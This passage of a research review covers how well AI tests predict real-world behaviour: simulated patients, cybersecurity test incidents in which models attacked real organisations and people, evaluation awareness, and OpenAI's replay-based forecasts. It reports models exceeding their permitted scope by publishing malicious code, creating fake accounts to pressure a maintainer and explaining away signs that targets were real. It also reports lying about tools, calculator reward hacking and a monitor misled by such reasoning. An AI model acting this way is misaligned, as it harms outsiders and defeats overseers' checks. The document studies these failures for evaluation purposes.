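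Later research suggests that patients simulated by models other than GPT-4o also lack variety. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. The simulated patients' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. Larger models, reasoning and more detailed personas reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative, according to research cited in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), and the choice of simulator can change how often the tested system succeeds.

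### Old models, acted symptoms and web searches

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment between August and October 2024, so the models they tested were already old when the study appeared in February 2026. Newer models know more medicine, but the models' lack of knowledge was not the participants' main difficulty. A better model could still help by asking for missing details and giving one clear recommendation.

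Tests without human participants give some reason to doubt that newer models do this reliably. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 clinical cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, which quotes a researcher from the same group, gives an error rate of 80% when the models had limited information. Many of Bean and colleagues' participants supplied only limited information.

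OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon used written cases to test its triage, meaning its judgement of how urgently a patient needs care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. But *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on whether the messages read like exam questions or like something a patient would write. *CARE-Bench* also gives an example from May 2026 in which ChatGPT-5.5 should have asked for more information but instead gave a reply that made it hard for a layperson to see what to do next.

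No published study seems to have repeated the human experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 yet. The closest is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 people registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Each participant read one of 48 cases, answered without help, and then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two answers can show whether people answer better after using a chatbot. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

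Another objection is that the participants were not ill. Real patients might try harder, and they can answer follow-up questions that the scenario does not cover. But they may also be frightened, and they have to notice and describe their own symptoms, whereas the participants had them in writing. These differences could raise or lower the error rate. They matter less for the comparison with the control group, who were also acting as patients.

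Because the control group could search the web, the study can test whether chatbots improve on what people already do. But no group had to answer without any help, so the study doesn't show that chatbots are useless. The result might also be different in a country without a public health website like the NHS's. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Payne warns that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The transcripts include dangerous advice, but chatbot users were not significantly worse at choosing the right level of care than people using other sources.

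Participants who had used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming conditions but more likely to recommend language models for medical purposes, so their opinions would not have revealed the problem. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised, blinded study, people rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings are also opinions, and do not show whether people reached better decisions.

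Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a small study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set in advance, but in up to six conversations they stepped in with a correction or extra information. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history. If 3% of all such conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 98.

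### Simulated users who play down their symptoms

In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to find and fix failures, not to forecast an error rate. They tested three WhatsApp chatbots. One in South Africa helps teachers and parents deal with children's hearing problems, one in Kenya coaches women with diabetes, and one in India checks whether people can safely join a breathing rehabilitation programme. Each ran on two models, Google's medically trained MedGemma and either ChatGPT or Claude.

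Each simulated user combined a persona, such as a woman who cannot afford the recommended food, with a scenario, such as bleeding during pregnancy. Local experts based the personas on samples of the chatbots' earlier conversations and revised the simulated conversations until they looked representative. The users mixed languages, misspelled the names of medicines and revealed symptoms gradually. Because simulated users are too agreeable by default, the researchers told some of them to resist advice. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, and another language model graded it against the local experts' criteria.

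Across more than 5,000 turns, the chatbots' main failure was withdrawing correct emergency advice. In one Kenyan conversation, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot rightly treated this as an emergency. She then said she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this could be normal and dropped its advice, although nothing she had added made it safe to wait. This conversation would have passed a test that ended after the chatbot's first reply.

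At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. After several rounds of fixes, it did so in all nine with both models. In the repeated test of the pregnancy case, it kept to its advice for seven turns, even when the user cited contrary advice from her midwife.

New instructions to the model were not enough, because some failures came from the software around it. In one conversation, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, but the software ended the session when the user sent a polite acknowledgement. In another, the software had returned a user to the main menu before she mentioned voices telling her to harm her baby, so neither the model nor a person received the message. Testing the model alone would have missed both faults. The developers changed the software so that a session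 could not end with a serious concern unresolved and such conversations went to a human operator.

The Indian chatbot's overall accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and by the last round it no longer enrolled anyone the physiotherapists had labelled as ineligible or in need of a referral. The South African chatbot's problems were less fully fixed. When a parent played down a child's possible meningitis, the revised chatbot refused seven times to agree that it was safe to wait until morning, but it never recommended anything more urgent than visiting a clinic or pharmacy soon.

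### Why live monitoring is still needed

Some of the chatbots were already in use during the tests. The teams made the fixes before releasing the revised safety features or extending the service to more people. Mittal and colleagues still require live monitoring, because they tested a limited set of personas and scenarios, and real conversations are longer and more varied. They also want developers to repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

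The researchers added scenarios between rounds, so the scores are not strictly comparable. In Kenya, a fault that carried information from one simulated user to the next also distorted the early scores. The researchers do not describe holding back any scenarios for testing, so the fixes may work less well on excuses they did not think of. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for Kenya, so it is unclear whether the revised chatbot sends too many people to hospital. The lead authors work for UserTrace, the company behind the testing tool, which is another reason to want an independent check.

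Most importantly, nobody compared the simulated failures with errors in live conversations. The chatbot's advice in the pregnancy case was wrong given the facts it had, so this is a real fault, however rare. But the simulation can't show how many women it affects, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to play down their symptoms. Replaying real conversations would test the chatbot on what real users wrote, but wouldn't show how they would have answered a different reply.

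The grader also judged only what the chatbots wrote. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, much of the information was lost after the chatbot replied, when people had to decide what to believe. Monitoring would therefore have to check the advice and, where possible, what the user did next. User ratings would be a poor substitute for these checks, as they were with the GPT-4o update.

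## Cybersecurity tests that touched real systems, and models that recognise tests

In 2026, developers and testers discovered that models had attacked real companies and people during cybersecurity tests that should have been harmless. These incidents allow a rare comparison between what models do in a test and what they do to real targets.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. To measure what the model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that would block such work in a released product.

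### Signs of reality that models explained away

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving four Claude models. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. An internal research model broke into systems it thought were other competitors' targets. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort the exercise and failed, then attacked a third party.

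Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as its honest belief. To check, the researchers showed each output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely evidence of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly treated the output as such evidence for only 1% of its actions. For 72%, it treated the output as part of the simulation, and for the rest it did not address whether the system was real.

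The comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the model in the run could ignore it. That model's instructions had also given it a reason to expect a simulation, and a person given the same instructions might have explained away a few odd signs too.

But a mistaken belief does not fully explain the model's behaviour. The researchers replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, and added evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of them, the same as before. It stopped publishing the software by the original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software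 in 22% of replays.

Telling Opus 4.7 that access was not permitted changed its behaviour more than evidence that the company was real. The model acted against the company's system in 69% of unmodified replays, and in 67% when the researchers added a record showing that the company had existed for years. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, it did so in 23% of replays, and nearly all of those involved only reading data. When they added a direct note from the operator, it did so in none.

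Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. They had a coverage gap, because the company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its testers had deliberately given the models internet access, as was their normal practice at the time. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer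 to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. During a long task, a model's earlier work becomes too long for it to process at once, so the software periodically replaces that work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information to it. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

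The researchers then used each edited summary in two ways. In one, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access responded to its actions. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 replays. The prohibition worked far better than the facts about the maintainer. Such instructions more usually come from the user, and one from the user might have worked better still.

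Other models showed the same inconsistency. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the experiment on seven models, and all except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the inconsistency was clear in just three models.

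### Why good answers are weak evidence of good conduct

A tester who relied on Mythos 5's answers to the fully edited summary would have predicted few or no attacks, and would have been wrong every time. The answers were useful evidence that the model could tell the attack was harmful, but they did not show whether it would consider the harm while trying to finish a difficult task.

Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. A questionnaire that asks about harm directly makes the model consider it, a step the model may skip in its normal work.

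An experiment with reminders supports the same conclusion. Anthropic inserted a message into Mythos 5's run telling it to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A short test that states a rule and immediately checks whether the model follows it may therefore greatly overestimate how often the model would obey that rule later in a long task.

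Models can also endorse a rule but argue that it does not apply. Anthropic asked the internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

The models' answers also depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of cases that it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover one.

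Asking a model whether an action is harmful can reveal a problem, because a model that doesn't recognise the harm has little reason to avoid the action. But a model that does recognise it may still take the action, so the tester also has to check how it behaves. When Anthropic replayed the incidents with newer models, Claude Opus 5 nearly always acknowledged that the reasoning in the research model's run was biased. Yet at the point in that run where the research model had turned to its neighbours' systems, Opus 5 almost never chose a less aggressive action.

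### Similar tests with very different failure rates

Both organisations then built simulated exercises to measure how common the behaviour was. Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts to solve an exercise. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope. Anthropic ran 150 tests per model in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and counted a wider range of severely harmful actions, including faking an identity and deceiving a person.

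| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests among the models they share, and it also accounted for nine of the ten runs in AISI's real incident. That is a fairly good result for using tests to compare models, although the researchers designed both tests after the incidents and partly to reproduce them.

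The rates carry over less well from simulation to real systems. With real internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). The simulated rate of 60% is about three times as high, even though it counts only attempts to deliver malicious code, while the real rate counts any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. Unlike the simulated runs, the real runs did not all begin with a record of failure, which may explain much of the difference.

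The two simulated tests gave different results for the newer Claude models. Opus 5 misbehaved in 1% of runs by one measure and 31% by the other. The measures define misbehaviour differently, and Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke it. Anthropic also does not know how often deployed models face impossible tasks or unclear permissions, so neither rate can be used to estimate how often they make errors.

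### Better behaviour or better recognition

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often. The attack rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, so newer models do not always attack less often.

The improvement in the Claude models may mean that Anthropic made them more careful, in which case they should also behave better towards real targets. Or it may mean that they have become better at recognising when their conduct is being tested, and behave well when they do. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5 did, but do not think their results can distinguish between the two explanations.

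A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, *h* its attack rate in those runs and *r* its attack rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$R = a\,h + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, so that *h* is zero and *r* is 60%. Opus 5 would then have to recognise 98% of the tests to have an attack rate of 1%, and Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise 99.5% to have a rate of 0.3%. If *r* is only 8%, the rate for Opus 4.8, they would have to recognise about 88% and 96%. Recognition could therefore easily account for part of the improvement, but it could account for all of it only if the models recognised nearly every test.

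Anthropic's replays of the incidents provide some evidence of a real improvement. The model saw output from the real internet up to the point of decision, and the researchers sampled only its next turn, so no simulated response could reveal that it was being tested. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 did poorly on the research model's run, so results from one decision may not generalise. The newer models were also continuing another model's work, which may have affected what they did next.

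In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions less often, even when they had concluded that the environment was fake. This also suggests that they are more careful, unless they suspected that the fake environment was a test of their conduct.

To separate the explanations, testers would have to change how likely a model is to recognise a test while keeping the task the same. If attacks become more common when recognition falls, the earlier good results depended on the model recognising the test. Comparing runs in which the model did and did not mention a test is less informative, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also differ in how strongly they encourage an attack.

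### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The most direct way to check whether a model recognises a test is to ask it what the task is for. Järviniemi and colleagues asked an open-ended question about this after each exercise, and Mythos 5 identified the exercise as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. This measures whether a model can work out the purpose when asked. By then, it can also see everything it did during the exercise, which may help it guess.

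Testers can instead read the reasoning a model writes while it works. In that reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The gap between 2% and 45% shows why a figure for evaluation awareness means little unless readers know how it was measured. The 2% figure is probably the better guide to what influenced the model's actions, but it misses any recognition the model did not write down.

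A model's written reasoning can also mislead a grader. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model used to detect dangerous behaviour, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the record included the model's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning.

The remaining method is to examine the model's internal activity. Examples are the linear probe in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* and a tool Anthropic used to translate internal activity into text. Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's translation indicated that the model was treating the environment as real. The tool can invent content, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

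These measurements mix two kinds of recognition, which the same model can show within one run and which affect test results in opposite ways. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may be less careful because it expects no real harm, so the test overestimates misbehaviour. If the model thinks somebody is testing its conduct, it may be more careful, and the test then underestimates misbehaviour.

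### Making a test look real

Testers can try to remove the signs that a scenario is a test. Rewriting the prompts helped somewhat in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, and researchers at OpenAI have replayed conversations with real users, which models less easily recognise as tests. Long cybersecurity exercises are harder to disguise because every response to the model's actions has to be believable. In 89% of AISI's simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that these responses were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%.

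Researchers can also leave the test unchanged and use steering to alter the model's internal activity. They look for a pattern that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and suppress it while the model works. They also have to suppress an unrelated pattern for comparison, since any interference may change behaviour. If the suppressed pattern covers both kinds of recognition, their effects may cancel out, so an unchanged attack rate would not prove that recognising tests has no effect on the model's behaviour.

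Anthropic did something similar by changing the model's text instead of its internal activity. It replayed the research model's run from the point where the model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, and supplied the first words of the model's reasoning.

| Start of the model's reasoning | Stopped the attack within ten turns |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.5% |
| Neutral words | 14% |
| A statement that the environment is real | 100% |
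| A statement that the environment is simulated | 0% |

The model's conclusion about its surroundings clearly affected its behaviour. The neutral words had some effect too, which is why the comparison matters. The first row also shows how lucky the original outcome was. Someone who read only the incident record would have credited the model with a restraint it rarely showed in replays.

### When recognition changes nothing

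A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. Mythos 5 is the clearest example, because evidence that the internet was real changed its stated view in most replays but did not change its actions. GPT-6 Astra nearly always stated that the simulated responses were fabricated, but it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, which its instructions did not permit even in a simulation.

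The opposing evidence comes mainly from the newest Claude models. After reading Opus 5.5's runs, Järviniemi and colleagues thought its good results might be partly due to it suspecting that the replays were an alignment test. They also found that such suspicions generally led models not to attack. Evaluators therefore have to measure the effect for each model and kind of behaviour. A high rate of test awareness is a reason to distrust a result that shows no misbehaviour, but it is not enough on its own to justify discarding a result.

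Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated, because models also say this when it is untrue. Mythos 5 stated that nobody was at risk when real people and real companies were involved, and some models make the same claim in deployment.

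## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour from replayed conversations

Developers can reuse conversations that people have had with an older model instead of inventing test inputs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replace the older model's last reply in such conversations with one from a model awaiting release, then count how often the new replies show a given kind of misbehaviour. They use this frequency to forecast how common the misbehaviour will be after release, a method they call deployment simulation. The forecast for emotional reliance, mentioned in connection with GPT-4o, came from this study. The study is an unusually direct check on whether test results predict errors in deployment, because the team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how often the model misbehaved in use.

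### From old conversations to a forecast

First, the researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each sampled message. Second, the new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. Fourth, the researchers add any such kinds to the list, finalise the grader's instructions for each kind, and record how often the grader flags each kind in the new replies. These rates are the forecasts. Fifth, after release, they run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the resulting rates with the forecasts.

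In the earlier formula for errors in use, the shares *p* come from the old conversations and the failure rates *f* come from the new replies. Nobody has to guess the shares or imitate the way users write. The forecast can still be wrong if users' conversations change after release, or if the model behaves differently in the replay than in the product.

The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, the programming tool Codex and conversations with attached files.

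The graders, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or presenting unfinished work as complete.

Since most of these behaviours are rare, the team measures errors as ratios. For a forecast *r̂* and a realised rate *r*, the multiplicative error is

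$$\max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\ \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5× across all the forecasts, but the largest errors were roughly ten times that. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. If 10 in 100,000 replies show a behaviour, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 both have an error of 1.5×.

### Forecasting rises and falls

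OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real conversations that the company selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, but a model that does better on them might still do better in use. Williams and colleagues therefore checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common with the next model.

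The prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases gave 27 comparisons.

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, GPT-5.4 only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| The same, all releases, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

OpenAI emphasises that the simulation gave the right direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the prompts. Only four of those comparisons concern GPT-5.4. The researchers worked out the other nine after the real rates were available. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, including those the prompts do not cover, the simulation gave the right direction for 84% of the large changes.

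Three of the six comparisons that the prompts got wrong were about extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the prompts, so their scores were tied, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. Its rate was 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and 0.8 for GPT-5.2, a difference of about one flagged reply in samples of 200,000 conversations. With extremist content excluded, the simulation's lead over the prompts shrinks to two comparisons out of ten.

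A more general weakness is that the prompts test only whether a model still makes its predecessors' mistakes, and a model can stop making those but fail just as often elsewhere. GPT-5.2 gave disallowed replies to 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 to none. In use, the rate of such replies fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

The researchers turned prompt scores into forecast rates by fitting a line for each kind of content through the results of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, this method forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0. The simulation's forecasts were better than the prompt-based ones for six of the nine kinds of content.

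### The guess that nothing changes

The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts (20 for each of three releases). Much of this correlation comes from stable differences in how common the behaviours are. The models conceal uncertainty in hundreds of replies per 100,000 and produce extremist content in only a few, so any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will correlate well with the actual rates.

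A very simple forecast, which assumes that each new model will behave exactly like the last one, does so too. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of 0.88 and a median error of 1.47× for the simulation, compared with 0.87 and 1.53× for the simple forecast. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
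| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation's forecast was within 5% of the new rate. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, when they actually became more common.

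The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the no-change guess. To test it, they gave each forecast *p* a penalty based on *K*, the number of flagged replies among *N* real ones:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

The average penalty is lowest when *p* equals the true rate. Errors on common behaviours increase the penalty more. A forecast of half the true rate adds about 100 times as much to the penalty when the true rate is 300 per 100,000 as when it is 3 per 100,000.

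The simulation had a lower penalty than the guess for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% figure but not this result.

The overall difference between the two methods came mostly from three behaviours. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and better on lying about tools, but the gain was smaller than the combined losses. The two methods performed almost equally on the other 17 behaviours combined.

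Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than the no-change guess for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold. It did better on only 3 of the other 9. Dividing the results this way favours the simulation, because the no-change guess is bound to do badly when a rate has changed a lot. A developer also does not learn which rates have changed until after the release.

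Before the release, the developer has only the forecasts. Eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate moved in the forecast direction in five of these cases and in the opposite direction in three, so a large forecast change was a reason to investigate but not a reliable warning.

It is probably safer to compare the simulated rates of both models, as the researchers did when forecasting whether rates would rise or fall, because errors that affect both simulations equally then cancel out. For harassment, the forecast was 36.5 and GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6, so the simulations indicated almost no change. Comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would instead suggest a big improvement.

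### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of doing arithmetic in its web browser and presenting it as a search. OpenAI considers this behaviour, known as calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new form of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied.

The researchers found that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have revealed the habit before GPT-5.1's release. The new model's replies showed the problem even though the old conversations contained no examples of it. This is evidence that the method can detect failures, though the researchers consider it limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

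The researchers also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. If a new kind had occurred in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases, and the chance of it containing fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. They could therefore rule out new kinds at or above this rate, if the audit detects any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The calculator habit is their main evidence that the audit is this sensitive.

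OpenAI detected calculator hacking but did not accurately forecast its rate for GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change, at 11.0 per 100,000, would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let *r*(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 replies in GPT-5.2's old conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) the rate when it replies in its own, and *r*(5.4) its real rate. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

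$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right shows the effect of using older conversations, since nothing else changes. The second shows the effect of the replay environment, since it compares the same model on the same kind of conversation inside and outside the replay. The two effects can partly cancel. If using older conversations raises a rate by 50% and the replay environment halves it, the forecast is only 25% too low.

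The environment mattered more for the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5×, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between the software they used to generate the replies and the kind ChatGPT uses. This explanation is plausible because calculator hacking depends on a tool, and a software mismatch is easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

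Older conversations still caused some error. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled from a long period and now think using only the latest conversations might have been better.

### Forecasts revised after release

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. The paper describes this as before the release, but two dates suggest the model was released on 5 March: the system card is dated that day, and the measurement period, which was to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. A day's difference would hardly matter, because the researchers had not yet collected any results.

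After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. They had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, and they had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

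| Version | Better than no change | p-value | Better than Challenging Prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The first forecasts did not significantly outperform either alternative method. The corrected forecasts narrowly outperformed Challenging Prompts, but the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and advise against treating this result as confirmed.

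The revision made at least one forecast worse. At launch, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The revised forecast was 36.5, further from the actual rate of 63.4.

### Whether models recognise a replay

A replay should also reduce the effect of evaluation awareness, because real conversations give a model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They showed complete conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people oversee or assess it.

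| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Benchmarks of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.8–29.1% |

The replays resembled real use far more than the other tests did. But the figures near 100% exaggerate how suspicious the model was during the tests, because the copies relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A maths exam looks like a test whether or not the model thinks about it. When the copies classed conversations from real use as tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

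The replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations, not those of an earlier model, so the rates might differ in a real forecast. The model's reasoning also mentioned tests less often in replays than in use. A reply in the online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggests that this is because models tend to mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and replays without simulated tools may contain fewer such surprises.

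The researchers did not report awareness rates for Challenging Prompts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, so they may be just as hard to recognise as tests. If so, evaluation awareness explains little of the simulation's advantage in forecasting rises and falls, and its use of a random sample instead of a selection of old failures explains more.

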